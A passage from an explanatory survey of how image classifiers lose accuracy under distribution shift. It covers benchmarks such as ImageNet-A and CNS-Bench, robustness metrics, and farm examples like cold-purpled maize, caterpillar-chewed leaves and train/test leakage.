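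new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The size of the effect is disputed. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the drop was below 3.6 points.

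Farm datasets can have the same problem. If one team discards every seedling that its labellers were unsure about and another team keeps them, the second team's test will be harder, even if both worked in the same field on the same day. An engineer who compares last year's photographs of green maize with this year's photographs of purple maize may then blame the cold for a difference in results that came from how the photographs were selected.

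In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately controlled the changes in appearance. They asked workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. Randomizing the background keeps a classifier from using an object's usual surroundings to identify it. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On the shared classes, networks published between 2012 and 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance.

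It is less clear how much of that drop came from rotation, background and viewpoint. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that Barbu and colleagues had given the classifiers whole cluttered scenes rather than just the object to be named. If a picture contains both a teapot and a chair, a classifier may correctly recognize the chair when the expected answer is the teapot. Borji also questioned some of the labels, but still found a substantial drop after accounting for these problems.

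For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues searched for existing photographs that a classifier gets wrong. The A refers to the "adversarial" selection of these unaltered photographs. The team downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a photograph if the networks classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then removed unclear pictures by hand. In the remaining 7,500 photographs, they saw signs that the classifiers used familiar shortcuts, such as relying heavily on colour and texture and associating shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders.

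DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal images of the same classes, and the team estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The low score shows that different networks fail on the same difficult photographs, but it is not an estimate of how often a classifier fails in use, because it does not measure how common such photographs are. The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, of which 8,925 (11%) passed the automatic filter, and further selection reduced these to 80.

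ImageNet-A also favours classifiers whose design differs from the one shared by the two networks used to select its images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A firm that builds a test set from all its weeding robot's mistakes in one summer faces the same problem. The test set is useful for finding faults, but it isn't a fair way to compare the old classifier with a new supplier's, because the old one scores zero on images chosen because it got them wrong.

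These scores are now out of date. Large models trained on web images classify most of ImageNet-A correctly, and some ordinary tests have little room left for improvement. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using the image features of DINOv3, a network with seven billion weights, scores 99.6% on CIFAR-10. The best network in Recht and colleagues' comparison scored 98.4%.

Newer training sets have also changed what the older benchmarks measure. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with about 85.5 million images from a range of sources, then searched for more pictures of subjects that had few. They also discarded severely blurred images. A network trained on these images may have seen many oddly placed chairs but little heavy blur. A small drop on ObjectNet could therefore mean that the network copes well with unfamiliar views, or that it saw many similar views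 in training.

### Generated images

Photo collections seldom show the same car under every depth of snow, from a light dusting to complete cover. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce such series. They use *nuisance shift* to mean a change that should not affect the image's class.

The generator is a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. For each combination of class and shift, the team trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to capture the difference between, say, "car" and "car in heavy snow". They then added the adapter to the generator in varying amounts:

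weights in use = original weights + s × adapter weights

At s = 0, the picture has no added snow, and a higher s adds more. The early steps largely determine the picture's layout, so the team switched the adapter off for the first quarter of all steps. The surfaces and surroundings could then change while the car kept roughly the same shape. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are artistic styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather or dirty air: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

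At a high setting, the generator may produce a picture that no longer shows a car. A classifier that doesn't label that picture a car shouldn't be charged with an error, because the correct class must stay the same. Dünkel and colleagues therefore ran four automatic checks and removed any picture that failed two of them. Two checks used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to measure how well the picture matched a text description of its class. The other two compared the picture with its unshifted version.

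On a hand-labelled set, this filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and 12% of the valid ones. A filter that used only CLIP's text matching removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the valid ones. The valid pictures that are lost are often the difficult ones, so removing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. In a user study of the filtered benchmark, about 1% of the images did not show their class.

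With a graded series, a tester can record the *failure point*, the smallest s at which the classifier gives a wrong answer for that picture. The number of failures rose gradually under snow, but in the cartoon style many occurred suddenly at around s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers switched to another ImageNet class, "comic book", at this point, which people might not call a mistake.

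The table gives results, averaged over the shifts, for networks of similar size. The score is again the relative corruption error, so a value of 0.6 means that the network's errors increased 60% as much as AlexNet's. A vision transformer, or ViT, divides an image into patches and calculates how they relate to each other. In self-supervised training, a network first learns from unlabeled images.

| Network | First stage of training | Relative corruption error |
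|---|---|---|
| ViT | labelled ImageNet | 0.926 |
| ResNet-152, a CNN | labelled ImageNet | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt, a modern CNN | labelled ImageNet | 0.686 |
| DeiT3, a ViT with a modern training recipe | labelled ImageNet | 0.610 |
| VMamba, a state-space model | labelled ImageNet | 0.574 |
| ViT | larger labelled set, ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| ViT | self-supervised (MAE) | 0.732 |
| ViT | self-supervised (MoCo v3) | 0.669 |
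| ViT | self-supervised (DINO) | 0.636 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models, which process the patches as a sequence, are more robust than transformers and CNNs. However, they base this on one such network, which leads DeiT3 by only 0.036. The modern training recipe reduced the ViT's score by 0.316, nearly nine times as much. Training apparently matters at least as much as network design, which agrees with what Burgert and colleagues found when they retrained ResNet-50. Dünkel and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised training helps more than a larger set of labelled images. That holds for DINO and MoCo v3, but MAE did slightly worse than training on the larger labelled set.

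The ranking of the networks sometimes depended on how severe the change was. As pictures became more like paintings, the ordinary ViT went from doing better than its rivals to doing worse. A buyer who expects only mild changes would not see this in an average over all levels.

Dünkel and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier, one of the generative classifiers described earlier, on about 12,000 of their snow and cartoon images. It lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for the MAE version. Generative classifiers may avoid the shortcuts in benchmarks such as Waterbirds and still be sensitive to snow.

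To compare generated weather with real weather, the team trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs that includes labelled weather conditions. The model's accuracy on generated weather stayed at around 95% up to s = 1.5 and fell from s = 2 onwards, most of all in fog, but was always higher than its accuracy on the real weather photographs. The team suggests that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. The generated weather may also have been milder.

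Dünkel and colleagues caution that a failure can't always be attributed to the intended shift. The generator was trained on captioned pictures in which some things tend to occur together, so increasing one may also change another. For instance, it might add bare trees and dim light along with the snow. A purple-maize version could have the same problem, because many online photographs of purple maize probably show plants short of phosphorus, which are often stunted too. The generated plants might then shrink as they turned purple, and the tester would not know which change had caused the error. Generated images also differ from photographs even without a shift. After the team had tuned the generator to imitate ImageNet, ResNet-50 still recognised only 74% of the unshifted pictures.

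### Human performance as the limit

A classifier will fail if the fog is thick enough, so a severity scale needs a point beyond which failure is acceptable. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues set that point by what people perceive. The group later applied the same principle in its experiment with altered cars, where it measured people's tolerance directly instead of estimating it.

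A robustness requirement can have three parts: a mathematical definition of the change, the range over which the machine must cope with it, and what each output should do. For example, if a pedestrian moves left in the picture, a detector's box should move with them, but its class and size should stay the same.

A program finds the range by increasing the change step by step and applying a measure that stands in for human judgement after each step. Hu and colleagues used a formula that predicts whether a person would notice the difference between two pictures. They applied it to one street photograph with added random noise and found that the noise should be invisible up to a variance of 0.067. They then tested the YOLOv4 detector on the same photograph with noise of variance 0.001. The detector failed because it labelled a sign as a traffic light, which it had not done before.

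There is reason to doubt the upper limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such programs, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter of the range from black to white. Most people would surely notice noise that strong. The failure at a variance of 0.001 is more convincing, since the standard deviation there is only about 0.03. Even so, the test used one photograph and one detector, and was intended to demonstrate the method. The noise also caused YOLOv4 to find a car it had missed in the original. Under a requirement that the answers stay the same, this is also a fault, although the second answer was better.

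Applying the idea to maize would require people who know maize. An engineer could recolour photographs of seedlings in steps from green to purple, mix them with photographs of weeds, and ask experienced weeders to sort them. The classifier would have to remain accurate up to the step at which the weeders begin to make mistakes. It is harder to write requirements for changes that are hard to put into a formula. Hu and colleagues leave open how to do this for a pedestrian's change of clothes or for shadows that cover part of an object, and the ragged holes in a cabbage leaf probably pose the same problem. Hu and colleagues also note that tests can show that a machine breaks a requirement but can't prove that it always meets it.

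### Which number should a buyer use?

The simplest measure is the *accuracy drop*, which is the accuracy on ordinary images minus the accuracy on shifted ones. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images. Suppose a test contains 800 green maize seedlings, 150 purple ones and 50 chewed ones, and a classifier recognises 95%, 60% and 70% of them, respectively. It gets 885 of the 1,000 right, an accuracy of 88.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%. This measure depends on someone thinking of the right groups. It is also less certain than the overall accuracy, because with only 150 purple seedlings the 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

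Neither measure separates robustness from general competence. A better classifier tends to do better on every test, including shifted ones. A new training method may therefore raise accuracy on shifted images only because it raises accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues proposed *effective robustness*, written ρ, to take this into account:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy on shifted images expected of a standard classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. The researchers estimated it by testing 78 standard ImageNet networks on both sets of images and fitting a curve. The line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 gives a rough idea of β. At an ordinary accuracy of 80%, it predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6%. A classifier that scored 80% on ordinary images and 71% on shifted ones would have an effective robustness of about 2.4 points.

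In an invented example with two maize classifiers, β is 72% for an ordinary accuracy of 90% and 60% for an ordinary accuracy of 80%.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on purple maize | Drop | Expected (β) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 72% | −2 points |
| Model B | 80% | 66% | 14 points | 60% | +6 points |

Model B has the smaller drop and the higher effective robustness, but Model A recognises more maize in both warm and cold weeks. A is the better choice for a grower because it would kill fewer healthy plants, although a supplier could truthfully advertise B as more robust.

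B is more interesting to an engineer because something in its training raised its shifted accuracy six points above what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Applying the same method to A might produce a classifier better than both, but it might not, so Taori and colleagues added a second check, *relative robustness*. This is the shifted accuracy of a network with the remedy minus that of the same network without it. They consider a remedy useful only if both this difference and the gain over predicted accuracy are positive.

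The second check, relative robustness, ruled out some apparent successes. One test scores a classifier on the worst frame from a short stretch of video. On this test, networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they did better than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they did worse on the video frames than networks without this training. The training had also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images.

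A buyer rarely has the information to calculate ρ, because estimating β requires test results for many standard classifiers on the same maize images. Plain scores under the conditions the machine will meet are more useful, preferably given as recall for the crop, with the number of plants tested in each condition. If one classifier is better on green maize and another on purple, the choice depends on how often the crop turns purple. For example, if Model C scores 92% on green maize and 60% on purple, it beats B by 12 points on green and loses by 6 on purple, so it saves more plants overall unless more than two-thirds of them are purple. A grower who could not tolerate heavy crop losses in a single morning might still prefer B.

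All of these figures require labelled images, which are not available when conditions have just changed, such as on the first morning after a cold night. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a classifier's error rate without labels, by comparing its answers with a blend of its own output and that of a large general model. On image benchmarks that included ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, the estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, slightly less than the 6.72 of the next best method. With errors of that size, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% would be easy to spot, but a fall to 85% would not be. None of the benchmarks tested whether a classifier could tell crops from weeds.

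### Do computed corruptions predict natural changes?

A program can add fog to 50,000 pictures overnight, but photographing cold-stressed maize means waiting for cold weather. Computed tests would be a convenient substitute if their results carried over to natural changes. Taori and colleagues checked this on 204 ImageNet networks, some of them specially trained to resist corruptions or attacks. For these and the networks trained on extra data, they compared effective robustness on computed corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

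The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to the new photographs was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.06, so robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness to the photographs. For robustness to deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05, or practically none. Comparisons with other collections of natural images led to similar conclusions.

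A few individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but networks trained on brightened or blurred pictures showed no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs. Only more training data helped on several kinds of natural shift, and it helped inconsistently. One network trained on 300 million images reduced the gap on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another trained on the same number had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

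These results are narrower than they look, though they are often a reason to distrust computed tests. The correlation concerns only robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. A network with high ordinary accuracy will still tend to do well on both kinds of images, so a computed test can help weed out poor classifiers. ImageNetV2 is also an unusual example of natural change, since its makers tried to keep everything the same. It contains no systematic fog, blur or discoloured objects, and robustness to computed fog might predict performance in real fog much better than performance on ImageNetV2. The networks tested also date from 2020 or earlier.

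Taori and colleagues also report a case in which training on computed changes helped. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two programs that distort pictures in varied ways, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Renditions change an object's colour and texture but largely keep its shape, which is closer to what cold does to maize than anything in ImageNetV2 is.

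The value of a computed test for a farm machine therefore depends on which change it imitates. Computed haze and defocus resemble real effects in the air and in the camera, and engineers have used them to test whether machines can still detect people. Pigment and insect damage change the plant itself, so the best test compares photographs of the same living plants before and after the change.

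## What happens when cold, pests or age change the plant itself?

Few studies have tested whether a classifier still recognises a plant's species after cold or pests have changed its appearance. Researchers have photographed chilled plants to detect stress and chewed leaves to measure damage, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after recognition test for maize purpled by cold or cabbages eaten by caterpillars. Age is the best-studied change, probably because a team that photographs the same field twice gets plants of two ages with no extra work.

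### Cold, drought and missing nutrients

In *Plant temperature stress detection with machine vision*, Li and Ling (1996) grew tomato plants at three temperatures, ranging from 24 °C by day and 21 °C at night down to 19.5 °C and 16.5 °C. They could detect the stress a week after it began, both from the area and profile of the canopy and from the light reflected by its underside. A difference of 4.5 °C was therefore enough to alter shape and brightness, which a classifier may rely on. The experiment doesn't show whether these changes would affect a classifier that tells tomatoes from weeds, because it was designed to detect stress.

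Work on nutrient shortage has the same gap. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) uses 1,366 leaf images sorted into classes that include iron deficiency, torn tissue and insect damage. Every image shows a peach leaf, so a classifier trained on them learns to identify the damage, but this doesn't show whether damage makes the species harder to recognize.

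The dissertation *Detection of stress factors in crop and weed species* reports one of the few results on telling stressed species apart. It used hyperspectral measurements, which divide reflected light into many narrow bands. Lack of water did not make crops and weeds harder to distinguish, and separation tended to improve as the stress increased. Statistical models built on one year's data averaged about 80% accuracy on other data.

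This is a good reason not to assume that stress always harms recognition. But an existing classifier can get worse even as the species become easier to separate. Suppose the crop has a greenness of 0.9 and the weeds 0.7, and a trained classifier puts the boundary at 0.8. Drought then lowers the crop to 0.6 and the weeds to 0.2. The gap has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, yet the classifier now labels every plant a weed. A new classifier trained on the dry plants could separate them more easily than before.

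### Plants of a different age

*weedNet* (2017) trained a network on multispectral drone images of sugar beet and weeds, then tested it on an image from a different growth stage, with smaller beets. The network labelled most of the crop as weed, a mistake that a weeding robot must avoid. However, the test used only one image, and the field may also have contained weeds that were new to the network.

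*Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection* (2018) describes a larger test in the opposite direction. The researchers trained their system on about 1,500 images of beets at the two-leaf stage, with leaves of around 1 cm². They tested it on images taken about ten days later in another part of the same field, when the plants averaged 6 cm². The system processed a sequence of images along the row, so it could use the crop's regular spacing as well as its appearance. It reached an average F1 score of 91%, higher than a baseline that used appearance alone. Spacing could also help after a cold night, since seedlings that turn purple stay in the same place.

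*WeedNet* (2025), a different system with almost the same name, identifies weed species. Its developers tested it on CWD30, an external collection of plant photographs, before and after *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of images). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Early stage | Middle stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.1 | 54.1 | 50.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 88.8 | 94.3 | 85.0 |

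Comparing the stages within a row gives a better idea of the effect of age than the 34.1% does, because the CWD30 images also differed markedly from the original training images in other ways. Fine-tuning raised the score for the middle stage by 40 points as well. Young plants scored 20 points below middle-aged ones before fine-tuning and 5.5 points below them afterwards.

After fine-tuning, the model scored lowest on the oldest plants, 9.3 points below its score on the middle stage. Old weeds may have seed heads and dying leaves, so senescence, the natural ageing and death of leaves, may cause errors. This is only weak evidence, because older plants also differ in size and flowering.

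Low scores for seedlings can also be misleading when the classes are growth stages. *Multi-growth stage plant recognition* (2023) trained detectors to find Palmer amaranth, a weed, in cotton and classify its growth stage. No detector scored above 26.9% mAP on the seedling class. But the detectors confused seedlings only with the two- to six-leaf stage of the same weed, a mistake that would not affect a weeding robot's work. They rarely confused the weed with the cotton canopy or with other weeds, apart from morningglory and grasses in the smallest classes.

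Box overlap also counts against small plants, because this mAP averages results over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but places it two pixels too low and two pixels too far to the right. For a plant 20 pixels wide and high, the overlap is

18² / (2 × 20² − 18²) = 324 / 476 = 0.68

For a plant 200 pixels across, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.96. If the required overlap is 0.7, the large plant's box counts as correct and the seedling's as wrong, although a laser would probably hit both plants.

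In some studies, other conditions changed along with age. *Assessing The Performance of YOLOv5 Algorithm for Detecting Volunteer Cotton Plants* (2022) reports 92% accuracy in finding stray cotton plants among young maize and 95% when the maize was older. But for the younger maize, the camera was four times as high and recorded less detail, while there were few weeds to confuse the detector. Accuracy was lower at the last stage, when weeds had become prominent. These scores therefore don't show how much of the difference came from growth.

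### Leaves with pieces missing

Wäldchen and Mäder (2017), in *Plant Species Identification Using Computer Vision Techniques*, reviewed 120 studies from 2005 to 2015. Only 21 proposed methods that could handle damaged or overlapping leaves. Based on the review's references, 12 studies dealt with damaged leaves and 14 with overlapping ones, including five that dealt with both. Most teams had scanned or photographed leaves against a plain background. The review covers the years before deep networks became standard in plant identification, so its count is weak evidence of current practice, but it shows how long researchers worked mainly with intact leaves.

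Damage matters for many of the older methods because 87 of the 120 studies used leaf shape. A common shape measure in the review is roundness:

R = 4πA / P²

where A is the leaf's area and P its perimeter. A circular leaf with a radius of 5 cm has R = 1. Now let caterpillars eat 12 round holes, each with a radius of 0.4 cm, which removes about 8% of the area. If the program measures only the outer edge, R falls to 0.92. If it also counts the edges of the holes, the perimeter nearly doubles and R falls to 0.24. Filling in the holes before measuring would restore R to 1. Bites at the margin are harder to repair, because the program first has to guess where the edge used to be. Taking the same area from the margin in 24 half-circles lowers R to about 0.51.

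Herbaria, which are collections of dried and pressed plants, contain many damaged leaves, but researchers tend to exclude them. Hussein, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Extraction of Phenotypic Leaf Traits of Individual Intact Herbarium Leaves*, built a program that keeps only intact leaves, because measurements of damaged ones can be misleading. That makes sense for measuring leaves, but a classifier trained on the output would have no chewed leaves to learn from. The filtering is also difficult. *GinJinn*, which describes a similar tool tried on ox-eye daisies, reports that intact leaves are rare on the sheets and that even people can find them hard to tell from damaged ones. The review *Application of Computer Vision and Machine Learning for Digitized Herbarium Specimens* (2021) lists overlapping and damaged leaves as needing further investigation.

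### How well do programs measure insect damage?

Ecologists have better data, although for a different task, estimating how much of a leaf insects have eaten. *Quantifying leaf herbivory* (Cornelissen, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods: judgement by eye, the image-analysis programs ImageJ and EBImage, and a deep-learning tool called HerbiEstim. For ImageJ and EBImage, people first prepared the pictures and filled in the leaf's outline where necessary. One set of leaves, from 24 tropical species, had natural damage. The other was 100 intact leaves in which the team punched holes of known size, away from the edges. The table gives the average percentage of leaf area lost.

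| Method | Natural damage | Punched holes |
|---|---|---|
| Known loss | – | 3.5 |
| Estimate by eye | 29.1 | 11.4 |
| ImageJ | 20.7 | 3.6 |
| EBImage | 19.7 | 3.5 |
| HerbiEstim | 9.8 | 3.0 |

On natural damage, the deep-learning tool estimated about half the loss that image analysis did, and it gave no values for five of the 24 species. Its average therefore covers fewer species than the other methods' averages, which may explain part of the gap. The missing species are unlikely to explain all of it, because the tool's values were about half those of image analysis for almost 60% of the plants.

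Leaves eaten at the margin caused most of the trouble. To calculate the loss, a program needs the leaf's original area. If caterpillars eat 20 cm² from the edge of a 100 cm² leaf and the program treats the remaining 80 cm² as the whole leaf, it will report no loss. Other software has the same problem. *Leaf Analyzer* calculates the loss from holes inside a leaf directly, but the user has to draw a missing margin by hand.

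These figures are for measuring leaf damage, so the 9.8% is not an error rate for recognising chewed plants. A weeding robot only needs to identify the plant as a cabbage, which it may be able to do from the leaf that remains. The comparison is still useful for designing tests. HerbiEstim did almost as well as image analysis on the punched leaves, so a developer who had tested it only on neat holes would have missed the fault. However, the natural damage was about six times as extensive as the punched damage, so the position of the holes may not be the only reason for the difference.

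### A claim about damaged crops

In *DepthCropSeg++*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a segmentation model on more than 28,000 images, and they conclude that it can handle crops damaged by pests or disease. They support this with example pictures but give no score for damaged plants. The model's task is also simpler than a weeding robot's, because it separates vegetation from background without identifying species. The researchers also show a failure in which the model misclassified withered weeds as healthy vegetation.

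There is some reason to expect the model to handle changes in colour. For almost 13,000 of the training images, a program produced the labels by estimating depth and marking whatever stood above the ground, and a leaf's height doesn't depend on its colour. But the program estimated depth from ordinary colour photographs, so discoloured leaves might still mislead it.

DepthCropSeg++'s overall score is too coarse to show whether the model detects holes in leaves. That score, 93.1% on a large test set, is mean intersection over union, the average of the model's overlap scores for vegetation and background. If caterpillars ate holes in 5% of a plant's area and a model marked the whole outline as leaf, including the holes, its overlap score for the plant would still be 95%. On soybeans, a crop absent from its training images, DepthCropSeg++ scored 90.1% overall but only 17.4% on a stricter measure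 that concentrates on plant edges, the part of the plant that caterpillars change most.

A proper test would start with chewed and intact plants from the same rows. People would trace each leaf and its holes by hand. The testers would then score the model separately on the damaged plants, for both the remaining leaf and the holes. For weeding, they would also have to check whether a classifier can identify the species from the region the model marked.

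### Household objects that change state

Outside farming, *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations* (Sarkar and Kak, 2024) studies changes in an object's state more systematically. Its dataset, ObjectsWithStateChange, contains 11,328 photographs of 331 household objects in 21 categories. The photographs show objects in different states, such as an umbrella open or folded, or a shirt on a hanger or in a heap. Sarkar and Kak used about three-quarters of each object's states for training and kept the rest to test whether the networks could recognise the same objects in new states.

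Given a single image, the five methods tested named the category correctly 82% to 89% of the time but identified the individual object only 25% to 78% of the time. Two red T-shirts and a red towel looked alike once crumpled. Telling maize from a grass weed is probably more like telling two similar shirts apart than telling shirts from umbrellas, so the lower scores may be more relevant to farming.

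The scores don't show how much the change of state itself reduced performance, because the test images also differed from the training images in pose, background and often lighting. There was no comparison set with the state held fixed. The three methods with the lowest scores for individual objects were not designed to tell apart objects in the same category, so they might have scored badly on unfolded shirts as well. The dataset includes plants, but they changed only in position, lighting and whether they were in flower, and none turned purple or lost part of a leaf.

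### The same 400 plants before and after a cold night

An experiment that isolates the cold would not be difficult to run. A team grows 400 maize seedlings in pots, photographs each one from above under fixed lamps with a fixed camera, and moves them all to a cold room for the night. The next day, it returns each pot to the same mark under the lamps and photographs it again. The same classifier, with unchanged weights, labels both sets. Suppose it produces these results:

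| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 324 | 60 | 384 |
| **Wrong before** | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Total** | 332 | 68 | 400 |

Recall for maize has fallen from 96% to 83%. Only the plants whose label changed contribute to the difference, so the loss is

(60 − 8) / 400 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points

Another 400 seedlings would give a slightly different number. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is

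√[60 + 8 − (60 − 8)² / 400] / 400 = √61.24 / 400 = 0.0196

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±3.8 points, so the loss is probably between about 9 and 17 points.

If the team had compared 400 warm seedlings with 400 different cold ones and found the same two percentages, the interval would have been ±4.2 points, which is barely wider. The main benefit of using the same plants is that the loss can't be due to the cold group containing seedlings that were already harder to classify.

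Some of the 60 failures might have happened without the cold, since seedlings grow overnight and no pot returns to exactly the same position. Keeping a second group of 400 in a warm room overnight would show how many. If the classifier goes from right to wrong on 12 of these plants and from wrong to right on 8, its accuracy on the warm group falls by 1 point. That leaves a 12-point drop due to the cold, with an interval of about ±4.4 points. The trial may have to run longer, because Christie and colleagues found more pigment after longer cold, and a longer trial would make the warm group more important.

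The interval accounts only for chance differences between seedlings like these, not for differences between nights, maize hybrids or cameras. A trial of 400 plants of a hybrid that never turns purple could show a loss close to zero. The team should therefore repeat the trial with several hybrids and expose weeds to the same cold, because the robot will spare any weed that the classifier starts to label as maize on its next pass. Someone who knows maize should also look at the failures, in case people can't recognise the plants either.

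The same design would work for insects. *BioLeaf* (2016) describes a phone application for measuring leaf damage. Its researchers starved caterpillars for 24 hours, then let them feed on soybean leaves for another 24. One group of leaves was uninjured and had not been exposed to caterpillars before the experiment. The researchers placed a portable white background behind the leaves so they didn't have to pick them. A classifier test would need photographs of whole plants against soil instead, but on the same schedule a before-and-after trial could take as little as two days.

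### Recoloured and perforated photographs

A cheaper substitute is to edit the "before" photographs. A program marks the leaves, then either changes them from green to purple or cuts holes in them and fills the holes with soil from elsewhere in the picture. The tester can then vary one thing at a time and, unlike with real caterpillar damage, control the exact amount. By removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the leaf from the same 400 pictures, the tester could find roughly where the classifier begins to fail.

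Editing photos to imitate leaf damage or colour change can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. A cut-out hole has a sharp border, and the soil inside it may be lit from the wrong side. If the classifier reacts to these traces, it will fail on pictures that could never be taken in a field. A tester can check for this by cutting out pieces of leaf and filling the gaps with matching leaf tissue. This leaves similar seams but no visible holes, so any errors it causes come from the editing. To check colour edits, the tester can make a small shift from one natural green to another.

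Simulated damage can also be too tidy. A program that scatters round holes across the middle of each leaf repeats the punched-hole test that HerbiEstim passed, but real caterpillars also eat from the margin or graze only the surface. Tracing bites from a few dozen chewed leaves would make the holes more realistic, although it would not reproduce how a damaged leaf curls.

Edited pictures are most useful alongside real ones. In the cold-room trial, the team could recolour each "before" photograph to match the same plant's colours the next day. If the classifier then fails on 55 of the plants it got wrong in the real photographs taken after the cold, colour explains most of the loss, and adding more purple seedlings to the training set is a sensible remedy. If it fails on only ten of them, wilting or some other change in shape is the more likely cause, and recolouring the training images would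 do little good.

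## How much accuracy is lost in a new field or orchard?

When a classifier is used on another farm, the soil, light, camera, plant variety and mix of weeds can all change at once. Researchers have measured the resulting losses in accuracy several times, and most are large. Working out how much of each loss comes from the plants' appearance is much harder.

Early studies of leaf disease found large drops in accuracy on photographs from new sources. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained networks on PlantVillage, the collection of single-leaf images in which Noyan later found a background shortcut. Their best network was 99.35% accurate on the test images, but accuracy fell to 31% on photographs from elsewhere. In *Deep learning models for plant disease detection and diagnosis*, Ferentinos (2018) also reported near-perfect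 results on laboratory images and far worse results on other photographs.

Mohanty and colleagues checked the PlantVillage collection for biases by repeating the training on greyscale images, and again on images of leaves with the background removed and strong colour casts corrected. The mean F1 score was 0.99 in colour, 0.98 in greyscale and 0.99 without backgrounds. But all of these tests used PlantVillage leaves, so a network that relied on the sharpness of one photographer's pictures, for example, could have scored well on all of them.

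### Near-duplicates in the test set

An inflated starting score makes a loss of accuracy look bigger. PlantVillage often contains several photographs of the same leaf. A random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier can succeed by matching a test image to a training image of the same leaf. Researchers call this *leakage*. Mohanty and colleagues knew which photographs showed the same leaf for 41,112 of their 54,306 images, and they kept all photographs of each of those leaves on one side of the split.

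In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026), a maize-disease classifier was tested on 800 near-duplicates of its training images and labelled them all correctly. Suppose another classifier is tested on 1,000 images, and correctly labels all 400 that are near-duplicates and 80% of the other 600. Its reported accuracy is (400 + 480) / 1,000, or 88%. If it then scores 70% in a new orchard, it seems to have lost 18 points, but 8 of them come from the near-duplicates in the first test.

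*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) compared a random split of wheat-head photographs with one in which a program grouped images that looked alike and kept each group whole. The final test used images from Asian sites held out from the start. The table gives mAP (0 to 100) for a small detector with ordinary training.

| Split | Validation images | Asian sites |
|---|---|---|
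| Random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Similar images kept together | 70.0 | 62.5 |

The stricter split lowered the validation score by ten points and hardly changed performance at the new sites. More than half of the apparent 18.5-point loss under the random split therefore depended on how the images were divided. Near-duplicates account for only part of this, because keeping groups whole also fills the validation set with less familiar scenes. The paper is a preprint from the company QpiAI, which proposes the stricter split as its own method.

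The inflation varies a lot. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) tested classifiers on pictures of single cells cut from larger medical images. When all cells from one parent image stayed on the same side of the split, accuracy fell from 90.48% to 78.40% on one benchmark, but only from 97.14% to 96.18% on another.

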